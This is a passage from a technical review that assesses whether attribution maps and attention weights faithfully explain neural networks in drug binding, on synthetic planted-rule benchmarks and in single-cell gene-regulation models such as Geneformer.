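| Average | 69.9% | 23.2% | 6.9% | 1.276 |

The interaction share does not rise steadily with affinity, although we would expect it to if this network used interactions to identify strong binding. The errors are small only for medium affinities, which suggests that the network predicts values close to the average for most complexes.

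Two of the models, however, clearly used interactions more as potency increased, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Research Sheds Light on How AI Predicts Compound Potency in Drug Development*. Mastropietro and colleagues therefore concluded that the networks do not fully account for the physics of binding, but that some of them combine memorised ligands with learned interaction patterns.

These shares need to be compared with the mix of edges in the graphs, because a random choice of edges would also favour the most common kind. Edges in a graph network also mix information, much as the layers of a transformer do. A bond inside the ligand can pass on a signal from the protein, so a high score for that bond does not prove memorisation. The ligand-only controls avoid this problem and support the same general conclusion about several other models.

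Varela-Rial, Maryanow and colleagues (2022), in *PlayMolecule Glimpse*, had earlier found more encouraging signs in K<sub>DEEP</sub>, a network that predicts affinity from a three-dimensional grid around the ligand. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients. For each complex, they located the highest-scoring point among the protein's features and the highest-scoring point among the ligand's. If the network uses interactions, the two points should be close together. Across PDBbind, they were much closer than randomly chosen points near atoms. The team also checked the method on a simpler network that detects overlapping atoms, where the right explanation is known, and the overlapping regions had high scores.

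The result of the comparison with random points could have another explanation. The ligand sits in the middle of the grid, so a network that gives more weight to the middle would also produce two nearby points. Comparing the scores with those from a network with random parameters would help rule this out.

The explanations were also unstable. Varela-Rial and colleagues rotated each complex or moved the ligand slightly and recorded which atom scored highest. On average, the same atom scored highest in only about two of ten versions, compared with about one in ten by chance. A chemist deciding which atom to modify could therefore get a different answer after rotating the complex. High scores also did not identify reliable predictions, as their correlation with the prediction error was close to zero. K<sub>DEEP</sub> itself was less accurate on unfamiliar examples. Its correlation with measured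 affinities was 0.79 on a randomly chosen test set, but between 0.09 and 0.70 when the test proteins and ligands had to differ from those in training.

### Training attention on known contacts

If a model trained only on affinities attends to the binding site, this would suggest that it discovered the site because the site helped with its predictions. Models such as MONN and ArkDTA also learn from known contacts between drugs and proteins, so their maps are predictions in their own right, like LocalMapper's atom maps. Researchers can score these maps on new complexes, and they may be very useful to a chemist who has no crystal structure. The test proteins should be unlike those in training, because related proteins often have their pockets in the same place. A simple baseline would copy the site from the most similar training protein.

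Training on contacts makes a map more plausible without necessarily making it more faithful. The network can learn to mark the pocket while still predicting the affinity from the ligand. Pruthi and colleagues showed with their gender-biased classifiers that training can make a map highlight something other than what the prediction depends on. A researcher could test a drug model for this by moving attention weights from the binding site to other residues and measuring the change in predicted affinity. If the map is faithful, the change should be larger than when the same amount of attention moves between residues outside the site. If the prediction stays the same, the map may still show correctly where the drug binds, but it does not explain the predicted affinity.

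## Attribution tests with a planted answer: synthetic molecules and climate data

A crystal structure or an atom map cannot show which atoms a network relied on. Researchers can partly get around this problem by labeling real molecules with an invented rule, for example that a molecule binds if it contains a benzene ring. The rule defines which atoms matter, so they can train a network on the labels and check whether its saliency maps highlight the ring.

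An attribution map can miss the planted rule for two reasons. The network may have learned something else that gives the same answers, in which case a faithful map should differ from the rule. Or the network may have learned the rule, but the explanation method represents it incorrectly. The map can look the same in both cases, and high accuracy on test data does not distinguish them.

### Sixteen invented binding rules

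McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, ran this test on drug-like molecules. They wrote 16 rules from ten chemical groups, joined by "and", "or" and "not", such as "naphthalene and no primary amine". For each rule, they drew molecules from the Zinc database and labelled them as binding or not binding. They took 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent groups to avoid obvious biases, and kept about a tenth for testing. They then trained a graph convolution network and a message-passing network on each rule.

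They explained the predictions with integrated gradients, using a blank molecule with all features set to zero as the baseline. They wanted the network to be undecided about the blank molecule, so they added it to the training data, labelled as binding half the time. The method also scored pairs of atoms, and they split each pair's score equally between its two atoms.

They then calculated an AUROC for each molecule, with the atoms named by the rule as the true cases. For example, the rule "fluoride and carbonyl" matches 4-fluoroacetophenone, a benzene ring with a fluorine atom at one end and an acetyl group at the other. Three of its ten non-hydrogen atoms belong to the rule: the fluorine, and the carbon and oxygen of the C=O group. The other seven are the ring carbons and a methyl carbon, which makes 21 pairs of one true and one false atom. If the oxygen and the fluorine score highest,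 followed by a ring carbon and then the carbonyl carbon, only one pair is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. If the C=O group scores highest and the fluorine lowest, 14 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.67.

For groups that had to be absent, the researchers reversed the sign of the scores, since atoms in these groups should count against binding. When a molecule had several correct answers, for example because it contained two benzene rings, they scored the map against each answer and kept the best result.

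The table shows some of the rules. "Test" is the network's AUROC on the molecules kept for testing, and "map" is the average AUROC of its maps. "Altered" is the network's AUROC on a set about 5,000 times larger, which McCloskey and colleagues made by adding or removing up to two atoms or bonds in nearly every chemically possible way.

| Rule | Graph convolution: test | Altered | Map | Message passing: test | Altered | Map |
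|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl (a benzene ring attached at one point) | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.89 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.77 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.70 | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.67 | 0.940 | 0.869 | 0.66 |
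| Unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.76 | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.62 |

The networks classified the test molecules almost perfectly, but their maps got worse as the rules became more complicated. To find out why, the researchers looked at molecules that a network had classified correctly but whose maps highlighted the wrong atoms. One of them contained a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. The map highlighted several ring atoms that were irrelevant to the rule. The researchers changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20.

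In a molecule labelled by the rule about fluoride, alkanes and alcohols, the researchers changed a C=O double bond to a single bond, and the prediction fell from 0.97 to 0.018. This change would normally create an alcohol, which the rule allows only if there is also a primary amine. The network may therefore have learned to reject alcohols without learning the exception.

McCloskey and colleagues found at least one such molecule for every rule with poor maps. They concluded that bias in the data had kept the networks from learning the rules. Zinc does not contain every possible molecule, so some fragments tend to occur with the groups in a rule. Balancing the data removes the correlations among the named groups, but not their correlations with other fragments. Because the test molecules come from the same database, a network that relies on these fragments still classifies them correctly.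 Real binding data have similar biases, as the ligand-only controls showed.

The altered molecules are good evidence that the networks had faults and that some of the "wrong" maps pointed to those faults, but they do not show that the faults explain all the low map scores. On the rule "fluoride and carbonyl", the message-passing network had an AUROC of 0.999 even on the altered molecules, so it had probably learned something very close to the rule, yet its maps scored only 0.61.

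The scoring may be partly responsible. By design, half the molecules for this rule contain just one of the two groups. If a molecule has fluorine but no carbonyl, it does not bind with or without the fluorine, so a faithful map need not highlight the fluorine. The score still counts this omission as an error. McCloskey and colleagues assumed that integrated gradients was faithful and did not compare their changes with equally large changes to atoms the map had not highlighted.

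They also applied the method to a more realistic hypothesis about ADRB2, a receptor for adrenaline. They labelled molecules from DUD-E as binding if they contained a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen. The network's AUROC on test molecules was 1.0, but its maps scored 0.11, far below guessing, and consistently highlighted only the nitrogen group. The rule covers nine atoms, so a map that ranked the nitrogen first and the other eight below everything else would also score 0.11 (1/9). Presumably few molecules in the set had the charged nitrogen without the rest of the pattern. The network still gave a prediction of 0.995 for a slightly altered molecule that broke the rule.

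The team recommends running this check before reading a binding mechanism from a network's maps. A network that cannot learn a hypothesised rule from perfectly labelled molecules is unlikely to learn it from noisy measurements on the same molecules. Passing the check does not show that the hypothesis is true, because the researchers supplied the labels.

Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, looked for remedies in simpler models whose input is a list of each molecule's fragments. Adding inactive molecules that shared fragments with the active ones made the attributions miss fewer relevant fragments. Most of the wrongly highlighted fragments resulted from correlations among fragments in the background data, and correcting for these correlations helped reveal the true rule.

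### Attention compared with other attribution methods

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) used four of these rules to compare explanation methods on four kinds of graph network. They trained many versions of each network and kept the most accurate tenth, all of which had a predictive performance above 95 per cent. Their null models, random maps and networks with random parameters, both scored at chance.

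Class activation mapping (CAM) and integrated gradients gave the most accurate maps. CAM works on networks that make a prediction from the sum of all the atoms' final vectors. It scores each atom by multiplying its vector by the output weights, which gives the amount the vector adds to the prediction. The vector also contains information from neighbouring atoms. The best CAM maps came from the simplest of the four networks.

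Attention weights "performed poorly". Only one of the networks, the graph attention network, has them, and they set how much information each atom receives from each neighbour. The researchers averaged the weights over the layers and split each bond's weight equally between its two atoms. Most other methods did worse on this network than on the rest, so the network itself may partly explain the poor result.

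The conversion from bonds to atoms may also have contributed. The weights an atom gives to its neighbours add up to 1, so every atom's score includes half of that total, whatever the network has learned. The rest of the score depends partly on how many other neighbours share the attention. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only one conversion.

Later work suggests that the method of converting attention weights into attributions matters. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) introduced GATT, which accounts for how information travels through successive layers. Its test data included an artificial network of 300 nodes with 80 house-shaped patterns attached, where the right explanation is the links within a house. These planted patterns were not molecules. The paper concludes that attention weights can capture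 what graph attention networks do if GATT converts them into attributions. This supports using attention as an ingredient of an explanation more than it supports the usual practice of showing raw weights.

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also deliberately taught networks a wrong rule by training them to recognise one chemical group while increasing how often a second group appeared with it. The networks became worse at recognising the first group alone and better at recognising the two together. A faithful map should then start to highlight both groups. On two of the networks, CAM and integrated gradients followed the change most consistently. The test is useful because methods score well when they reveal a model's mistake. However, a network trained on two groups that always appear together could rely on only one of them, so the test is imperfect.

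Two further results complicate the ranking. The maps became less accurate late in training, even when the networks were not overfitting, so a network's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its maps. One of the benchmark's tasks also lacked a properly planted answer. According to *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021), the networks learned to predict measured solubility in water, while the reference maps came from a formula for how a substance divides between water and octanol. These properties are related but different, so a faithful map could receive a low score.

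### Exact contributions in a synthetic climate

Rules about chemical groups show which atoms should matter, but not by how much. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, designed a benchmark that gives an exact number for every part of the input. The task is to predict a region's climate from a world map of sea-surface temperatures, expressed as deviations from the seasonal average. The map has 458 grid cells. The researchers generated a million artificial maps in which cells rise and fall together as they do in real observations. They calculated the climate value for each map with an invented function:

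$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Here $x_i$ is the temperature deviation in cell *i*, and $C_i$ is a continuous piecewise linear function that equals zero when the temperature is average. Since the full function is the sum of the $C_i(x_i)$ over all cells, cell *i* contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$.

A network trained on 900,000 maps explained 99 per cent of the variation in the remaining 100,000. Mamalakis and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each attribution method's map and the true contributions.

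| Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input | about 0 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 |
| Setting one cell to zero | about 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | about 0.8 |

The gradient failed because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each cell, rather than how much each cell contributes. Suppose a cell's contribution is twice its temperature deviation, and the cell is one unit colder than average. It contributes −2, but its gradient is +2, because warming it would raise the prediction. When the cell is warmer than average, the signs agree. Over many maps, the agreements and disagreements roughly cancel. A gradient map can still show sensitivity correctly, so the error would lie in reading it as a map of contributions.

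Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the prediction and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units according to how much each contributed. One popular variant considers only positive contributions, which gives every cell the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction when the Atlantic had lowered it. The map showed such cells with the wrong sign rather than leaving them out, as a scientist might expect. The problem did not occur when the team explained a linear model, so a check on such a simple model would have missed it.

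The benchmark can separate the two causes of a wrong map. All the methods in the table explained the same network, so the gap between 0 and 0.8 comes from the methods. The gap between 0.8 and 1 has a different cause, at least for integrated gradients. If the network had learned *F* exactly, the formula would give

$$x_i\int_0^1 C_i'(t x_i)\,dt=C_i(x_i)-C_i(0)=C_i(x_i)$$

and the map would be perfect. Setting one cell to zero would also give $C_i(x_i)$. Apart from small numerical errors, the shortfall must therefore come from the network, even though its predictions were almost perfect. The likely reason is that neighbouring seas warm and cool together, so a network can credit one cell with its neighbour's effect at little cost in accuracy.

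The linear model's results confirm that a good attribution method can give inaccurate maps when the model is poor. For a linear model, gradient times input gives each cell's exact contribution to the prediction. But this model explained only 65 per cent of the variation, and its maps had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the ground truth.

A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), extended the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image analysis. The images contained circular and square frames. Circles counted towards one class and squares against it, so the researchers could again check whether a map's signs were correct.

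### Checking that the network uses the rule

Newer benchmarks do more to rule out the network as the source of the error. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) labels 50,000 real molecules by seven rules. Three check for boron, phosphorus and halogens, respectively. The other four concern the double ring indole, a list of 480 patterns that cause false alarms in laboratory screening, the number of rings, and large rings.

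Two tests checked whether the best network had learned the rules. The first replaced the atoms named by the rule with carbon and left the labels unchanged. The network's F1 score fell from 99.8 per cent to zero for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 per cent for indole. For the screening patterns it fell only from 94 to 40 per cent, so the network was probably also using other features. The second test used nonsense molecules built from random atoms, and the network still recognised single elements and indole almost perfectly. This is much stronger evidence than ordinary test accuracy, because random molecules lack the features that usually occur alongside a group.

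Even so, the maps were mediocre. Integrated gradients averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on molecules that contained the pattern. Guided backpropagation scored highest, at 0.87, although it gave nearly the same map for trained and random networks in the test by Adebayo and colleagues. A simple baseline would help to interpret these scores. For example, ranking atoms by how rare their element is would also pick out boron.

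Proszewska and colleagues also tested molecules without the pattern, where they expected no atom to stand out. Maps from integrated gradients met this standard in about 39 per cent of cases. PGMExplainer, which models the statistical links between atoms and predictions, met it in 98 per cent but was worse at locating patterns, with an AUROC of 0.76. The standard is debatable. If a single atom keeps a molecule from containing indole, a network might reject the molecule because of that atom, and a faithful map would highlight it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a trained network uses only the intended pattern.

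*XAI-Units* (2025) draws the stricter conclusion that a planted answer is trustworthy only when researchers also build the model by hand, because different models can fit the same data equally well. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built such models for chemistry in *WOMBAT*, setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern. An atom stays active from one layer to the next only if it is joined to the right neighbours by the right bonds, and the network's output is positive if at least one atom stays active through every layer. For each pattern, the team tested the network on more than five million molecules that lack the pattern and on the available molecules that contain it, and found no errors.

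They built two versions of each network with different final steps. One takes the highest value among the atoms, and the other combines the atoms so that the output is exactly 0 or 1. Both versions classify every molecule identically. The table shows the average AUROC of the maps over the 14 patterns.

| Method | Highest value | Output of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
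| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The gradient methods fall from nearly perfect to chance level, although the rule and the predictions stay the same. When the output is exactly 1, the network is in a flat region like the one in the introduction to saliency maps, where the gradient is zero. PGExplainer fails because it scores a bond from the final activity of the atoms at its ends, and many relevant atoms in these networks are inactive by the last layer.

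Integrated gradients also made mistakes. In one molecule, it scored a carbon outside the pattern higher than an NH<sub>2</sub> group inside it, although the carbon had no effect on the prediction. This happened because, on the path from the blank baseline to the real molecule, the carbon briefly strengthens the network's internal activity near the point where the output starts to rise. The method adds this effect to the carbon's score.

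Matuszek and colleagues then made the problem worse by adding four layers that only pass information along. The predictions did not change, but integrated gradients ranked every atom of the pattern above all other atoms in only 7.6 per cent of molecules. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so a good average can hide small errors in most maps.

In these hand-built networks, any error in a map must come from the attribution method. However, the networks are unlike those used in practice. The patterns contain no rings, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the results to rank methods or to estimate how often they fail on trained networks. Integrated gradients scored higher here than in the benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues, but this does not prove that training caused the difference, because the patterns and designs also differ. Still, on molecules without the pattern, integrated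 gradients produced no false highlights in any of the hand-built networks, so some of the highlights that looked spurious in trained networks may reflect what those networks compute.

### Rules simpler than nature

The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a distinctive feature to a background signal at a known time, so researchers can test attribution maps for time series without building everything from scratch. But all these planted answers are simple enough to write down. The climate function lets each patch of sea act independently, whereas real oceans and atmospheres interact. The chemical rules check only whether a group is present, but real binding also depends on shape, flexibility, water and the protein. Real measurements also contain noise, which the planted labels lack.

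A method that fails on a simple rule deserves less trust on a complicated one, at least with a similar network, but a method that succeeds on a simple rule may still fail on a complicated one. For example, integrated gradients would be exact for the climate function because the cells do not interact, but it is not guaranteed to be exact when they do. Researchers have begun to plant more complicated behaviour in language models by training them to pursue hidden objectives, as a later section describes.

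*Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) criticises earlier tests for lacking correct answers drawn from realistic experiments. It compares attributions for small molecules with the molecules' positions in real binding sites and with notes experts made before the modelling. It reports that the models identified the important regions for a wide range of proteins. The chemistry in this test is realistic, but the original problem of finding out what the network used returns.

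## Gene regulation in single-cell models

Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, but a nerve cell and a liver cell use different ones. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and, for most genes, builds a protein from the copy. A cell that does this *expresses* the gene, and biologists measure how strongly by counting the RNA copies. *Transcription factors* are proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the expression of other genes, called their targets. A *gene regulatory network* is a diagram with an arrow from each transcription factor to each of its targets.

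Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in individual cells. Two genes are *co-expressed* if their counts rise and fall together across cells. Co-expression suggests that one gene may regulate the other, but as with correlated positions in a protein, the link may be indirect, because a third gene may control both. Co-expression also has no direction, so it can't be used to tell which gene is the regulator and which is the target.

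Researchers can find out what a gene controls by lowering its expression and seeing what changes. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) lowers the expression of one chosen gene, which is called a knockdown. In a CRISPRi screen, researchers knock down a different gene in each group of cells, sequence the cells and compare them with untreated ones. The largest screen in this section covers 2,024 knockdowns in more than 640,000 cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line. These screens are a good reference for the effects of a knockdown but a weaker one for direct regulation, because a gene's expression may also change through a long chain of other effects or because the cell is under stress.

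### The claims for scGPT and Geneformer

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on tens of millions of single cells. Both treat each gene as an input element. scGPT receives the genes with their expression values and learns to predict hidden values. Geneformer receives a list of the cell's genes, ordered from most to least expressed, and learns to predict hidden genes. As in the protein models, each attention table has an entry for every pair of elements. If gene A regulates gene B, the model might put a high attention weight on that pair, and a biologist could read the network from the table.

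*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) notes that the original papers on both models present this as a key application. A review, *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, illustrates the procedure for scGPT. Researchers fine-tune the model on a CRISPR screen, average its attention weights over cells in the same state, and compare cells in which a transcription factor is repressed with control cells. The review then checks the 20 most affected genes against known targets of one transcription factor, BHLHE40. Like the case studies of drug complexes, this single example needs a comparison with chance.

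The claims for Geneformer are broader and depend less on attention. In a 2024 interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, its developer Christina Theodoris said that it could predict which genes are central to a network and which genes a transcription factor targets. She also said that simulated perturbations had pointed to a new transcription factor in heart muscle cells, and that experiments had confirmed its importance for contraction. These claims concern the model's predictions, so they could hold even if its attention table were useless as a gene network.

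Other researchers assumed that the models had learned gene regulation. Kommu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Regulatory Network Inference from Pre-trained Single-Cell Transcriptomics Transformer*, built a network-inference method on a similar model, scBERT. They cited the papers on scGPT, Geneformer and other models as showing "a strong understanding of gene-gene interactions across cells".

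### Attention, correlation and variance

Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, tested the attention claim in February 2026. His main test used a version of Geneformer with 18 layers of 18 heads each. For each knockdown in K562 cells, he ranked 1,999 other genes by the attention weights between them and the blocked gene. He then calculated the AUROC to measure how well this ranking identified the genes whose expression had changed, on average about 56 per knockdown. He used the attention weights of layer 13, which he had chosen beforehand because it agreed best with known regulation in a separate set of brain cells.

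Across 280 knockdowns, Geneformer's attention reached an average AUROC of 0.704. Correlation between the blocked gene and every other gene, calculated from 2,000 untreated cells, did about as well (0.703), even though Geneformer was extensively pretrained.

Even simpler baselines did much better than attention. The variance of a gene's expression across untreated cells does not depend on which gene was blocked, so it gives the same ranking for every knockdown, yet its AUROC was 0.881. The average expression of each gene and the share of cells in which sequencing failed to detect it also beat attention. The table gives these scores and the results for RPE1, a retinal cell line discussed below.

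| Score used to rank genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Share of cells without a detected copy | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change when correlation is added | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

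Attention would still have scored well below variance if a different layer had been chosen. Layer 15 had the highest AUROC in the main analysis, at 0.743, and a supplementary analysis gives 0.787 for layer 14.

### How a map can agree with biology without describing regulation

Variance in a gene's expression helps predict whether a perturbation will change it, because some genes respond to almost anything. In a plain-language account of his study, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov explains that genes with variable, high or frequently detected expression are more likely to change after any perturbation. This is partly biological, since some genes readily change with a cell's growth or stress. Statistics probably contribute too, because a change is hard to detect in a gene that sequencing rarely picks up.

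Suppose genes V and W vary a lot between untreated cells, while X, Y and Z hardly vary. Blocking gene A changes V and W. Blocking gene B changes V, W and X. An attention map gives V and W the same high weight and the other three the same low weight, whichever gene is blocked. For A, the map ranks every changed gene above every unchanged one, so its AUROC is 1. For B, there are six pairs of one changed and one unchanged gene. The map ranks four pairs correctly and ties on two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

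The map has the same row for A as for B, even though both scores look impressive. It contains no information about what either gene regulates, and it misses X, the one gene that distinguishes them. The MGF-DTA maps had a similar problem, since they were the same for every drug.

Geneformer could easily learn such a pattern. Its input lists genes in order of expression, so a head that attends more to genes near the top of the list would give similar weights for every query gene. This is only a possible mechanism, but it would explain why attention follows the properties of single genes.

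*Central Dogma Transformer II* compares the model's attention weights for the transcription factor GFI1B with the effects of GFI1B in an experiment. Of the 100 genes with the highest weights, 28 were also among the 100 with the largest effects, compared with about four expected for random lists drawn from the model's 2,361 genes. The paper concludes that the attention maps recover known regulatory relationships. But a random list is a weak baseline, because several of the top genes control cell division, and such genes vary strongly in any population of dividing cells. Counting how many of the 100 most variable genes are also among the 100 with the largest effects would show whether attention identifies affected genes better than variability does.

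### The incremental-value test

Attention could still be useful if it contained information that variance does not. To test this, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression to predict whether a gene's expression would change after a knockdown, using only the gene's variance, average expression and detection rate. He then trained a second model that also used the attention weight between that gene and the knocked-down gene. If attention carries extra information about the pair, the second model should make better predictions for knockdowns that neither model has seen.

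On 559,720 gene pairs, the first model reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation instead lowered it by 0.002. He repeated the test on unseen target genes, on pairs where both genes were unseen, and with decision trees, which can find more complicated relationships than logistic regression. The largest gain was 0.009, an improvement of less than 4 per cent, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

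This is strong evidence against using Geneformer's attention to predict the effects of knockdowns. It is weaker evidence about transcription factors. They showed the same pattern as the other genes, but they made up only 14 of the 280 blocked genes. Most of the other 266 affect the expression of other genes only indirectly, so even a perfect map of direct regulation would miss most of the knockdowns' effects.

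He also matched each gene that changed with up to five unchanged genes that had similar variance, average expression and detection rate. Among these matched genes, the AUROC fell to 0.609 for attention and 0.574 for correlation. Adding attention to the gene-level features again made no difference.

The two matched results for attention are hard to reconcile. With perfect matching, the gene-level features would have been useless among the matched genes, and a score with an AUROC of 0.609 should have added something to them. The matching was probably imperfect, so attention may have picked up the remaining differences in expression. The regression may also have missed a small real signal, because it fitted one coefficient to all knockdowns, and attention weights may be generally higher for some blocked genes than for others. The AUROC, by contrast, is an average over rankings within single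 knockdowns. A simple test would be to rank the genes for each knockdown by the attention weights of a different blocked gene. If the AUROC stayed the same, the attention map would contain nothing specific to each pair of genes.

### A lead over correlation in RPE1 cells

In RPE1 cells, attention scored 0.75 and correlation scored 0.66 across more than 1,100 knockdowns. Comparing only these two scores would probably lead someone to conclude that Geneformer had learned regulation that correlation misses.

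But variance alone reached 0.866, and the three gene-level features together reached 0.942. Adding attention to them raised this by only 0.0001. Among matched genes, attention fell to 0.568 and correlation to 0.561. Kendiukhov concludes that attention beat correlation because it was a better proxy for the properties of single genes, and the results fit this explanation well.

The comparison between attention and correlation also depends heavily on which genes are candidates. Across 418 RPE1 knockdowns, correlation led 0.723 to 0.699 with 3,309 candidate genes, but attention led 0.762 to 0.593 with only the 2,000 most variable of those genes. In K562 cells where researchers had activated genes instead of blocking them, correlation led 0.65 to 0.55. The supplement gives two figures for attention's lead on the original K562 knockdowns, 0.001 and 0.060. They may come from different layers, but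 the text does not explain the difference. These inconsistent results do not affect the incremental-value test, which does not depend on whether attention or correlation scores higher.

### Two corrections for expression

Kendiukhov also compared attention with TRRUST, a database of published links between transcription factors and their targets. He reports that attention lost about 76 per cent of its agreement with TRRUST after a correction for expression. Elsewhere he reports that it kept 97 per cent after a different correction.

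The first correction removed whatever the expression of the individual genes could predict. Layer 13's AUROC against TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54, which reduced its margin above chance from 0.16 to 0.04. The second correction removed the co-expression of each gene pair and barely changed the correlation between attention and being listed in TRRUST, which went from 0.363 to 0.353.

Both results can be true if attention favours strongly expressed genes and TRRUST also contains many of them because biologists have studied them more. The agreement between attention and TRRUST would then remain after correcting for co-expression but disappear after correcting for each gene's expression level.

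A null model supports this reading. It shuffled the links in TRRUST but kept each transcription factor's number of targets and each target's number of regulators. Attention scored 0.63 against the shuffled links and 0.66 against the real ones, so it mostly identified genes with many known links and did little to identify which genes were linked to each other. The difference between the two scores was barely statistically significant.

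These results do not fit the study's title, which states that attention captures co-expression. If co-expression had explained the agreement with TRRUST, the second correction would have removed it. According to the supplement, gene-level features are the main confound. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) cites the study under a revised title, which states that attention scores "add no incremental value over gene-level features" for predicting perturbation targets. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better.

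### Differences between layers

The attention tables do contain biological information, however. Kendiukhov compared every layer of Geneformer with several databases and found that different layers matched different kinds of biology. Agreement with STRING, a database of protein interactions, was highest in the first layer, at 0.640, and tended to decline in later layers. Agreement with TRRUST tended to rise and peaked at 0.750 in layer 15, compared with 0.649 for correlation. The model had not been trained to separate protein interactions from gene regulation.

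The change across layers is less gradual than "early" and "late" might suggest. Agreement with TRRUST rose from 0.558 in the first layer to 0.691 in the second, and was lower again in the middle of the network. The 97 per cent figure shows that co-expression does not explain the peak in layer 15. But the correction for gene-level features is more important. It removed most of the agreement in layer 13, and he does not report it for layer 15.

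The signal is also too weak to pick out individual links. TRRUST lists 175 links among the roughly two million gene pairs in this test. None of the 1,000 pairs with the highest attention weights was in TRRUST, whichever layer he used. TRRUST is incomplete, so some of these pairs may be real links that nobody has published. Still, with so few true links, an AUROC of 0.75 does not give a biologist a useful list of candidates for an experiment.

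The signal may be stronger for some transcription factors than for others. Kendiukhov reports a signal reliably above chance for 7 of 18 factors. But 13 of the 18 had only one or two known targets among the genes tested, so each of their scores depends on where one or two genes rank. The supplement is also unclear about whether this result concerns attention. One part describes the scores as attention, while the overview table lists the related null-model analysis under correlation.

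### Grouping cells by state

Many regulatory links are active only in certain cells. If a link produces a score of 0.5 in a tenth of the cells and zero in the rest, its average over all cells is 0.05, which is too low to stand out among thousands of other links. Kendiukhov therefore proposes grouping cells with similar states, scoring each pair of genes within each group, and combining the scores, for example by taking the highest. He calls this Cell-State Stratified Interpretability.

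When the number of kidney cells increased from 200 to 1,000, scGPT's strongest links matched the TRRUST database less well in all nine runs. But this result depends on the measure, because the AUROC over all pairs rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells grew to 3,000. Only 51 of about 3.7 million candidate pairs were true links, so hardly any appeared among the strongest links in any run.

According to the main text, grouping improved the recovery of known links in brain tissue by a factor of up to 1.85, but in the supplement this factor appears in a table of simulated data, where the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900 when the groups were known exactly. The gains on real attention weights were much smaller. For 497 brain cells, the largest improvement in any layer was 0.060, from 0.529 to 0.590, and layer 13 did not improve. Even the 0.060 is probably a little too high, because each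 layer's score is the best from several ways of combining the groups.

In another test, on data modelled on blood cells, grouping cells recovered all 22 known links, compared with 19 without it. The added links included one specific to B cells and another to a type of T cell, as expected from the dilution argument. The improvement was not quite significant after correction for the number of tests in the study. Grouping cells is sensible when a sample contains many cell types, but it has not been shown to make attention more useful for predicting knockdowns.

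### The layer at which the ablation was read

In his plain-language account, Kendiukhov calls the result of the ablation experiment the most striking in the study. He ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each agreed with TRRUST and called the best ones "regulatory". He switched off sets of heads and measured how well attention still predicted the effects of knockdowns. Removing the top 50 regulatory heads made no significant difference, but removing 20 random heads did. He concluded that the model least needs the heads that agree best with known regulation.

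Whether this follows depends on which layer Kendiukhov took the score from. A transformer computes its layers in order, so removing something from layer 14 cannot change the attention weights in layer 13. He does not name the layer he used for this experiment, but the AUROC before any removal was 0.704, the same as layer 13's score in the main test. The supplement's list of results also suggests layer 13.

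| Component removed | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 15 | 0.0000 |
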